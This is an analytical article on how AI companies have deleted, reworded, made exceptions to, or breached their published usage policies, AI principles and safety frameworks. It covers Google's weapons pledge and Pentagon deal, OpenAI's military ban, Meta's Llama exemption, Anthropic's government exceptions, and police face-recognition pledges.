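# Reversals of corporate AI use policies and the gap between stated and actual safety commitments

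## What a published limit on AI is, and who can change it

Companies that build AI systems publish rules that prohibit customers from using their systems for certain purposes, such as designing weapons or tracking people without consent. They also publish limits on their own conduct, naming work they will refuse or precautions they will take before training or releasing a more capable model. Since 2018, when Google published its AI Principles, companies have mostly written these limits themselves and have mostly been free to change them.

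Several companies have deleted their published limits on AI, narrowed them or made them conditional, and critics accuse some companies of ignoring limits that are still in force. A few have kept a limit despite serious consequences for themselves. Whether a company broke a promise in any of these cases depends a good deal on how it worded the limit and what kind of document the limit appeared in.

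### Five kinds of text

*AI principles* are a company's public statement of what it will and will not build, with no customer as a party to it. Google wrote its 2018 principles as a list of things "we will" do. OpenAI's current Principles for National Security Partnerships cover work for armed forces, police and intelligence agencies. In them, OpenAI writes that "we will not support use of OpenAI tools for" a short list of purposes, the first of which is mass domestic surveillance.

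A *usage policy* is a company's published rules on what customers may do with its AI systems. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid many uses, including weapons development, real-money gambling, and "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for its Claude models applies to everyone who submits anything to them, including people who use Claude through another company's software.

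A *safety framework* is a developer's published plan that links dangerous capabilities of its models to the safeguards it says it will apply. Many frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which specify a safeguard or pause that follows if a model reaches a stated capability. For example, one capability in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is giving significant help to people with basic scientific training who want to make biological or chemical weapons. The corresponding safeguards include filters on the model's answers, access controls and protection against theft of the model. The policy also requires a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

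A *voluntary commitment* is a pledge to a government or the public that has no legal force of its own. AI companies made one jointly at the White House in July 2023. Google later wrote in a progress report, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, that "we committed to specific practices" for safe and trustworthy development.

*Contract terms* bind a particular supplier and a particular customer. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* are "an agreement between Anthropic and you" (or the school that employs you), and they take effect when the customer consents or first uses the service, whichever comes first. OpenAI has an agreement with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025). In explaining it, OpenAI criticised other AI developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work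 and argued that its own approach, which includes contract language, gives better protection.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Who can change it, and with what notice | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI principles | The company | The public | The company, at any time | No outsider, on the principles alone |
| Usage policy | The company | Customers and end users | The company; about a month's notice in autumn 2026 | The company, against the user |
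| Safety framework | The company | The public, staff, regulators | The company (at Anthropic, its board); notice can be nil | The board and internal officers; regulators where a law applies |
| Voluntary commitment | Government and companies | Government and the public | No company can rewrite a joint text alone, but any can stop acting on it | Nobody in court, on the pledge alone |
| Contract terms | The parties, often on the supplier's standard form | The customer | The parties, as the contract provides | Either party, in court if need be |

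### Who holds the pen

A usage policy binds the customer, even when a company cites it as evidence of its own restraint. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use and can warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user. An OpenAI customer who thinks the company has made a mistake can appeal to OpenAI. Neither policy gives users comparable power over the company. In October 2026 OpenAI wrote its national security principles into its usage policy, so a government customer that ignores them now risks losing access, but OpenAI still decides whether to act.

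Both companies also reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI may grant them to specific partners case by case. Under its policy, Anthropic may loosen restrictions for some government customers through contracts that "tailor use restrictions" to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic itself judges the remaining safeguards adequate.

Recent notice periods for usage policy changes have been fairly generous. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) came out on 8 October, 35 days before its rules took effect on 12 November, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its own revision the same autumn. But the policies set no minimum notice period, and a safety framework can change faster. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may learn of a change only on that day.

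Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are proposed by its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy. The board approves them "in consultation with" the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to protect its public mission. A stricter rule applies to some decisions made under the policy. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, both the board and the Trust must give approval when Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to existing risk. The Trust can therefore block some decisions made under the policy, but it is only consulted on changes to the policy itself.

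The Trust's larger influence is indirect. It can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority of the board that votes on changes, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). But all seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the Trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees might do this to neutralise the trustees in a dispute over, say, delaying a model for more tests. Any one founder could block the move by refusing, and nothing in NPR's account suggests that anyone has tried it.

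Enforcement of the framework is also mostly internal. Staff can report suspected violations, anonymously or by name, and Anthropic promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but the review doesn't cover whether those procedures led to safe decisions.

### What the wording decides

"We will not" is the strongest of the common formulas because it covers future conduct. OpenAI uses it in the summary of its national security principles. In the detailed list, it mostly writes "do not support" for the same uses and bases this on its current understanding of the technology. Read strictly, that wording describes a present position, which OpenAI could later give up without contradicting itself. For genocide and war crimes, it returns to "will not". The variation may be accidental, but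 it affects how firm the promise is.

What a limit prohibits matters at least as much as the verb it uses. OpenAI's limit on domestic surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, and some specific abuses such as retaliation against people who exercise their rights. A large monitoring programme that a statute authorises and constrains may well fall outside it. OpenAI also rules out the use of force without "appropriate" human judgment, but explains that this does not require a human decision on each action the system takes.

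A company that says "we aim to" promises only to try, so it breaks no promise if it tries and fails. Anthropic aims to have independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. It also has a separate set of recommendations for the whole industry that it says it cannot commit to following alone. An aim can still be specific enough to check. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves a goal from February 2026 to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons filters that does at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme together. Anthropic stated "moderate confidence" that it could do this, and reported success in October. The company judged its own work, but outsiders at least know what it was supposed to achieve and by when, which they could not learn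 from a word like "appropriate".

A rule that applies "except where authorised" mainly establishes who decides what is allowed. OpenAI's ban on weapons development and use states no exception, but further down the same page the company reserves the right to make exceptions to "certain restrictions" without saying which. Its national security principles also do not categorically rule out help with military targeting. The ban therefore applies to an ordinary customer, but a defence ministry may be able to seek an exception.

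### Who relies on these texts

Outsiders cannot watch a company train a model, and they seldom see its contracts with governments, so for many of them the published text is the best available evidence of how the company will behave.

People who care about the risks of AI use such texts to choose an employer, and they may give up better pay elsewhere because of them. Customers also rely on them when choosing a supplier. A hospital or school wants some assurance about the supplier's conduct, while a software firm that builds on Claude or ChatGPT needs to know whether its product will still be allowed next year. Safety promises are therefore commercially valuable, and NPR describes Anthropic as having built its reputation on the promise that safe AI matters more than winning the commercial race.

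Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added investors to its audience, and the company addressed them more cautiously. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of an "obsession with safety" that had been part of the company from the start. In its prospectus, however, the company warned that "there can be no assurance" that its safeguards would prove adequate. Both statements can be true, since Amodei was describing the company's motive, which does not guarantee that its safeguards will work.

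Legislators have also written laws that build on companies' own documents. California's SB 53, for example, attaches legal duties to large developers' safety frameworks, and Anthropic keeps separate compliance documents for such laws.

### Reversal and breach

A *reversal* is a change that lets a company do what its earlier published text ruled out. It can take four forms.

A company can delete a limit outright, as Google did with its pledge on weapons and surveillance. Smaller deletions attract less attention. In its October 2026 update, Anthropic dropped a blanket ban on personalised voter targeting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. Campaigns may now use Claude to prepare voter information in several languages, for example, but deceptive targeting is still banned. The same update spelled out the bans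 on weapons and surveillance in more detail. So a reversal isn't necessarily harmful, and it can be part of an update that is stricter elsewhere.

Rewording can leave a clause in place but narrow what it covers. Until July 2026, Anthropic's framework required the company to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance. It now requires sharing them with at least 200 employees, out of about 5,300 according to NPR, and the rest of the cleared staff get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some information and the company's growth. Many rewordings don't reverse a policy. When Anthropic rewrote its surveillance rules in 2025, it stated that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited".

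Readers can test a claim like that only if the old text is still available. Anthropic keeps superseded versions online, including its *Usage Policy* (2024), with a notice that a newer version has replaced it. OpenAI links to its previous version and publishes a changelog that goes back to February 2021. Four of the changelog's fourteen entries describe a change as making something clearer. Those descriptions may be accurate, but they are OpenAI's own, and readers can tell whether a clarification also permitted something new only by comparing the two texts.

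An exception exempts a chosen partner from a clause that still applies to everyone else. Exceptions are hard for outsiders to detect because the terms may be in a private contract. If the earlier policy already allowed the company to make exceptions, making one does not reverse the written policy. Any reversal happened when the company added that power.

A company can change what a published limit means without changing its wording. OpenAI expects its national security principles to acquire meaning through decisions on particular projects, as in a common-law system, and refers to a growing body of "case law". It plans to share these precedents within the company and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. The precedents could make the limits stricter, but they could also loosen them without any change to the published page, for example if OpenAI's reviewers gradually came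 to accept less human involvement as "appropriate".

In a *breach*, the text stays the same but the company's conduct departs from it. Anthropic (2026) lists some small breaches on its history page for the Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024, the company reviewed the policy's first year and found that it had finished one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk minimal. Another item is harder to classify. Anthropic had replaced some placeholder tasks in a test of model autonomy, and it conceded that on one reading of the old policy it should have amended the policy first.

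The October 2024 version settled that ambiguity and also lengthened the evaluation interval from three months to six. The longer interval was a reversal, and under it the late evaluation would not have been the breach it was under the old one. Counting only breaches therefore favours companies that rewrite their rules in time, while counting only reversals misses companies that leave an old promise on their website and ignore it.

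## Deleting a limit: Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google was one of its suppliers. The software marked objects such as vehicles in the video so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. Google called the work non-offensive, but more than 4,000 of its staff signed a letter against it, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. They asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building technology for warfare. Dozens of workers resigned the month after the letter, as Kelleher reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), though a later account in International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) gives the number only as "several".

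Google gave way on the project itself. It confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and days later, on 7 June 2018, it published its AI Principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people. He called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development", in words that Becker's Hospital Review's *The 4 types of AI Google says it won’t develop* quotes. Below the objectives came four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

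1. technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm (where there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks);
2. weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
3. technologies that gather or use information for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
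4. technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The pledge was narrower than the policy the staff had asked for. Pichai wrote that Google would go on working with governments and armed forces in many other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' health care, and search and rescue. He also left room for change, writing in *Google 的AI* (Pichai, 2018), the company's Chinese version of the announcement, that Google would keep adjusting its approach as it learned from experience.

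The new principles may not have ruled out Maven. Software that labels vehicles in a video is not a weapon, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on how many human decisions come between the label and a strike.

### Military work while the pledge stood

At first, the principles led Google to give up some business. In October 2018 it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles and partly because it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Three years later it bid for a share of the successor contract, and in December 2022 the Pentagon chose it as one of four suppliers to share up to $9 billion of cloud computing work.

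In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud services to the Israeli government. Google has described Nimbus as work for ordinary ministries and not for weapons or intelligence services. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) instead describes it as a contract that provides advanced AI tools to Israel's military and its top weapons manufacturers. TIME reported in 2024 that Israel's Defence Ministry was a Google customer. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that by April 2025 Google was selling its services, including AI from its DeepMind laboratory, to the armed forces of the United States and Israel.

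Cloud storage and general-purpose AI tools don't have injury as their principal purpose, so a supplier can sell them to an army without building a weapon in the sense of the pledge's second exclusion. Critics could argue that the clause also covers a technology's "implementation", and that a general image-recognition tool inside a targeting system would be a harmful implementation. The surveillance clause is more difficult for Google because it has no principal-purpose test. Showing a breach of either clause would require knowing what the customer did with the tools, but the public evidence on Nimbus mostly concerns what Google supplied.

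The stronger complaint is therefore about the pledge's apparent spirit. Google had promised only to avoid certain products, and it said in the same announcement that other military work would continue. But staff who had protested against Maven could reasonably have understood the principles as a promise to stay away from war.

### What Google deleted in February 2025

On 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after publishing its AI principles, Google removed their whole list of excluded applications. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced the change in a blog post titled *Responsible AI: Our 2024 report and ongoing work*. Most of the post covered Google's annual progress report and a new version of its safety framework. The principles came third, under the heading "Updating AI Principles".

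| 2018 text | After 4 February 2025 |
|---|---|
| No technologies likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, benefits must substantially outweigh it | The exclusion is gone, but Google still assesses "whether the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
| No weapons or technologies meant to injure people | No counterpart |
| No surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No counterpart |
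| No technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | A general undertaking to "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of both |
| Seven objectives for AI applications | Three tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress |
| Other military work continues, with examples | No examples; companies and governments should together create AI that "supports national security" |

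Two of the four exclusions thus survive in a weaker form. Google did not replace the other two, which named types of product and were the easiest for an outsider to check a particular contract against. The remaining commitments depend on how Google itself weighs benefits and risks.

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that Google was "updating" its principles "to focus on" the three tenets. They did not mention weapons or surveillance, or say that the company had withdrawn a commitment, so a reader who did not know the 2018 text could have finished the post without learning that anything had been removed.

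They gave several reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and standards bodies, including the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization, had published their own principles, and Google now based its progress report on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI, and they believed democracies should lead. Finally, they wrote that Google would consider whether a project needed bespoke research or relied on widely available technology.

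The first two reasons explain why a company might rewrite principles from 2018, but they don't explain this deletion. The NIST framework is a method for managing risk and doesn't list forbidden uses, so it can't replace a ban on weapons. The growth of general-purpose AI does make a ban on products harder to apply, but the 2018 clause already dealt with tools that have many uses by considering their principal purpose. Only the argument from competition and national security gives a direct motive for dropping limits on military work.

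Hassabis made that argument more openly two months later, when Perrigo asked whether he had compromised. He denied it, saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments. He also distinguished AI that anyone could obtain, since open models were nearly as good as the best, from bespoke work, where Google planned to concentrate on fields such as cyber defence and biosecurity. Although he had just acknowledged that Google had "updated things recently", he claimed that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google still weighed benefits against harms and respected international law. That claim is fair for the first and fourth exclusions but wrong for the second and third.

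Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, as International Business Times UK noted. Google still presents the principles as a guide to its conduct. In its February 2026 progress report, it calls them "north star standards", according to PC Gamer.

### DeepMind's own promises

When Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders reportedly obtained a stricter limit than any in Google's principles. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary, Hassabis sold the company on condition that nothing like Google's later Pentagon agreement would happen. Turner (2026) wrote the same month in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google had explicitly promised never to use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes.

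Neither account is the origin of the claim. Turner's wording closely matches Perrigo's from fifteen months earlier, and the 2025 interview is better evidence because it includes Hassabis's response. Perrigo told him that he had signed a 2014 contract barring Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Hassabis answered at length without disputing this, which makes it likely that some such term existed. But the contract isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how the term defined military use, how long it lasted, or whether Google needed DeepMind's consent to end it.

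The condition seems to have been part of a wider attempt to keep some independence. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 feature, recounts that Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating terms that would let DeepMind operate as a separate entity and use Google's money and computing power without losing control. In an article for Transformer, Turner cites Hassabis's account to his biographer that he at first wanted "trustless" safety guarantees, which would hold whether or not the parties trusted each other. He later decided instead to build trust and keep a say in Google's decisions.

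In 2018 DeepMind also signed the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge as an organisation, and Hassabis signed it personally. Signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Google could not change this joint text, so the pledge remained in place after the company's 2025 edit and during its 2026 negotiations with the Pentagon.

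### The classified agreement

Google's military business grew quickly after the deletion. It was among the companies that received Pentagon AI contracts in July 2025. In December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for all defence personnel that ran on Google's Gemini chatbot, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents to the department's workforce of three million, according to International Business Times UK. All of this work was unclassified.

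On 27 April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The company called this an amendment to an existing contract. The full text is not public, and what is known of it comes mainly from a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, summarised in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. The parties agree that the system is not intended for, and "should not" be used for, mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

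Some news reports described the first term as a bar on such uses, which probably overstates it. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, argued that "should not" imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. He also pointed out that surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances, and that Google might then have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with them. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person reviews a target between its identification and the order to fire. Both readings rest on quoted passages, and a clause that has not leaked could change them. But it is hard to see how Google could enforce the first term, given the term that denies it a veto.

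Even if it had been binding, the contract's wording would have protected much less than the 2018 principles. It mentions only mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate oversight, whereas the principles covered weapons in general and applied international norms to surveillance anywhere.

It is uncertain whether the old principles would have stopped the agreement. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so Google could have argued, as with cloud services, that injury wasn't its principal purpose. That defence would have become difficult once the company agreed to alter its filters for military missions. Google would at least have had to explain publicly how a contract open to any lawful use fitted a promise not to build weapons. Deleting the promise removed that need. When the BBC asked about the military work in October 2026, a spokesperson replied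 that Google reviews such contracts for "compliance with our acceptable use policies and AI principles", according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. The answer may well be accurate, since the current principles contain no clause on weapons.

DeepMind's 2018 pledge is harder to reconcile with the agreement. If the Pentagon used Gemini in a weapon that chose its own targets, DeepMind would be supporting the use of such a weapon. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but neither the public nor most of DeepMind's staff could find out if it happened on a classified network.

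### Protest and departures

Many of Google's employees had spent months urging the company to refuse such an agreement. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a supply chain risk designation, which bars a supplier's products from defence contracts, because Anthropic insisted on limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than 900 Google employees then publicly urged their company to support the same limits. About 250 signed a separate petition, organised by Turner, to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and another signatory of the 2018 pledge. Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google because it had dropped the Maven contract under staff pressure in 2018, according to a March New York Times report that Turner quotes.

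Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, tried to offer management an alternative to a plain refusal by drafting 25 pages of contract terms with two main standards. Google's AI would not select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it would not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who weren't already under investigation. The terms would still allow missile defence and much intelligence analysis. Turner says that Hassabis asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the draft, but that they never did. This is only Turner's side of the story, and he concedes that readers can't verify what he writes about private conversations.

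More than 600 employees, over 20 of them directors or vice presidents, signed a last letter to Pichai. They argued that Google's representatives could not know how the customer used the technology in classified work, so the only sure way to avoid complicity was to refuse such work. Google signed the contract the same day. Transformer reported that the company did not announce it to staff, who learned of it from news stories. Turner and Transformer's source, an unnamed DeepMind researcher, both recalled senior managers repeatedly insisting that Google would not accept the Pentagon's demands. The two may be the same person, so these may not be separate accounts.

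The 2026 protest had far less effect than the one in 2018, when Google let a contract lapse and wrote a pledge. This time Google kept the contract, and on 1 May the government named it among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). However, Google dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest for voice-controlled drone swarms after its entry had advanced, so it still declines some weapons-related work, though no published principle now requires it to.

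Several employees left instead. Turner resigned in June, as did a Google director, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026). Dean left in August to found a company, and no public evidence links his departure to the agreement. In October, the researcher Andreas Kirsch resigned and told the BBC that Google's oversight was not "meaningful enough" for military and classified settings. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on electricity grids, also resigned that month. She had stopped working the day after news of the agreement broke, using sick leave and holiday, and she objected to both Nimbus and the Pentagon contract. She had earlier told Bloomberg that when staff raised concerns, the company encouraged them to trust its leadership.

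## Narrowing a limit by rewording and exception

Google deleted its ban on weapons work. Rewordings and exceptions are harder to spot than a deletion, because someone who checks whether a policy still prohibits weapons may find that it does and not notice how much more the company now permits.

Companies often describe changes of this kind as clarifications, and some of them are. A change is a reversal, at least for a particular use and customer, if the company's terms forbade that use before the change and allow it afterwards. Planning a military operation is one such use to check. If nobody can find a use that went from forbidden to allowed, the change was a clarification. The comparison has to include any exceptions the company has granted, because the published policy doesn't bind a customer who has one.

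The newly allowed use may be minor. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) let only US police forces use Claude for office work such as call centre support and summarising documents. In 2024 the company extended this to police in more countries, as it explained in *Updating our Usage Policy*. The change allowed something the old policy had forbidden, but few people would object to police summarising documents.

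### OpenAI and "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The replacement prohibited customers from harming themselves or others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, which The Intercept revealed two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

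OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the company had wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, he said OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to a statement quoted by Army Technology, OpenAI was already working with DARPA by then, and it had not been clear whether the old ban on "military" use allowed such projects.

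The old text gives this explanation some support. It listed the ban on military use under the heading of physical harm, and a tool that finds security holes in open source software is unlikely to injure anyone, so OpenAI could argue that harmless work for the armed forces had always been allowed. But most readers would have taken "military and warfare" to cover any work for them, and at Davos that month Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military".

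If she was right, writing software for an army's supply office was forbidden on 9 January and allowed on 11 January, which makes the change a reversal. It is less certain that OpenAI ever enforced the ban. The year before, the company had refused to tell The Intercept whether it would, and the outlet found custom ChatGPT bots that suggested US military staff were already using the system for paperwork.

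Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies military AI, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as the product did not directly involve weapons development, narrowly defined. Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower restriction could open up a lucrative market.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a US maker of drones and other autonomous military systems. They planned to use OpenAI's models to improve systems that detect, assess and respond to hostile drones, and OpenAI said the work would help protect US troops. The old policy would have prohibited this on almost any reading, since air defence is military and carries a high risk of physical harm. So even if the January edit only clarified the status of DARPA's cybersecurity project, it was a reversal for the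 work with Anduril.

The partnership is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of the new policy. Felix had said that the policy barred any use of OpenAI's technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. Counter-drone systems typically jam or destroy drones. OpenAI could answer that its models only help people interpret sensor data and that other equipment does the shooting. Suchman had already called that kind of distinction disingenuous, because a weapon depends on its command and control systems.

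The software company Applied Intuition has since proposed using OpenAI's technology closer to the weapons themselves. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the company led a successful entry in the Pentagon drone-swarm contest from which Google withdrew, and that it planned to use an OpenAI model to translate commanders' spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.

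### Meta's exemption for US defence

Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, under a licence that forbids certain uses. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited uses related to "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", along with anything covered by US arms export rules. The ban was at least as broad as OpenAI's old one.

Meta never removed the ban. In November 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) that the company was making Llama available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to private firms that support them. He named fourteen partners, including Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir, but did not mention the ban. NDTV reported that Meta was making an exception to it.

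The first uses varied. Oracle was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it for tasks such as generating code. Scale AI was adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is close to the core meaning of "military" and "warfare".

Clegg's main argument was about competition. He expected one open source standard to emerge for AI worldwide, as Linux and Android had in their fields, and he wanted it to be American rather than Chinese. He also argued that countries using AI for national security have a responsibility to do so ethically and in line with international law. Both are reasons to change the policy, and he did not claim that the old text had been unclear.

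Meta reversed its policy on military use of Llama for the firms it exempted. The exemption let Scale AI use Llama to plan military operations, which the published policy prohibited. Assaad (2024), in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software*, wrote that the decision appeared to contravene Meta's own policy. That is too strong if it means Meta broke a rule, because the policy is a set of promises that users make to Meta, and Meta can release a user from them.

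Meta's published policy now gives a poor idea of which uses Meta allows. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a later generation of models, repeats the military ban and contains no exception for governments. The exception appears elsewhere, for example in Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, where Meta says that government agencies and their partners can ask permission for prohibited uses, which it considers "on a case-by-case basis". Meta also says there that it cannot see what people do with Llama after downloading it, unless they publish the results or send them to Meta. It would therefore have trouble checking whether an exempted contractor kept to the "responsible and ethical uses" Clegg described.

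### Anthropic's exceptions for intelligence work

Anthropic never had a general ban on military customers. Its 2023 policy prohibited designing or using weapons, covertly tracking people, and "battlefield management applications". These rules allowed a defence ministry to use Claude for accounting or translation, but restricted much intelligence work, which often involves tracking people without their consent.

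In mid-2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions for some government agencies into its contracts. *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained that "carefully selected" agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomacy. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in place.

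Anthropic thus openly acknowledged that it was allowing something its general rules restricted. It has also published more than Meta has about how it decides on exceptions. According to *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), Anthropic considers an agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, how far independent and democratic bodies oversee the agency, and whether the agency is willing to keep talking to Anthropic. Anthropic does not publish the resulting contracts, so outsiders can't check how it applies these criteria.

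Anthropic's archive does not make clear when the company gave itself this power. It holds two copies of the usage policy, both marked as effective on 6 June 2024. Only one has a paragraph on government contracts, and the rules for ordinary users are the same in both. Anthropic probably added the paragraph when it introduced the exceptions, without changing the date, but neither copy shows which came first.

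In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that they would give US intelligence and defence agencies access to Claude through Palantir's software, hosted by Amazon Web Services. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) lists tasks that include processing large amounts of complex data and identifying patterns. An intelligence agency would need an exception for some of this work, but a defence agency analysing its spare parts orders would not.

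The public descriptions are too general to show whether every use stayed within the exceptions. Battlefield management remained off limits, but the same analysis of troop movements can warn diplomats of an attack or help a commander plan one. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the limits that Anthropic had kept.

Anthropic's rules for police changed less visibly. The June 2024 policy banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application" apart from office work, searches for missing persons and related tasks. By November 2026, Anthropic instead banned law enforcement applications that violate or impair people's liberty or rights, and specific practices such as predictive policing and suggesting whom to arrest. Police applications were now allowed by default rather than forbidden. For instance, police reconstruction of a road accident would have been hard to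 fit into the old exceptions, but the new text doesn't appear to forbid it.

If the new default dates from the August 2025 rewrite, Anthropic's assurance that nothing had changed was wrong for uses like the accident reconstruction. The rules were still strict enough to cause complaints, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* relayed a report that law enforcement agencies felt stifled by them.

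### Police face recognition

Four companies had earlier placed limits on selling face recognition to police, and their pledges show how much can depend on the original wording. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, did so in 2019 after its ethics board advised that the technology was not reliable enough. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft followed within days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd.

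| Company | Pledge | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Axon | No face matching on its body cameras for the time being | In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list |
| IBM | No more "general purpose" face recognition software; opposition to its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling | In 2023, won a £54.7 million contract for a UK Home Office biometrics platform that includes face matching for police |
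| Amazon | A one-year halt to police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service | In 2021, extended the halt until further notice |
| Microsoft | No sales to US police departments until a national law grounded in human rights was in force | In 2024, wrote a ban on face recognition by US police into the terms of its Azure OpenAI service |

Microsoft strengthened its pledge, at least for that service. Amazon also went further than it had first promised, though the scope of its halt later came into question. In January 2024, the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project that used Rekognition to find items such as weapons and nudity in images. The disclosure did not establish whether the FBI would also match faces, so it does not prove that Amazon had lifted the halt.

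Whether IBM broke its 2020 commitment on face recognition depends on the words "general purpose". The company argued that the Home Office platform was consistent with the commitment because it compares photographs of suspects with a database and cannot process live video. A system built for one customer is arguably not a general-purpose product, so IBM may not have reversed anything it wrote. But many people had understood the pledge to mean that IBM was leaving face recognition altogether, and its 2020 letter to Congress did little to discourage that impression.

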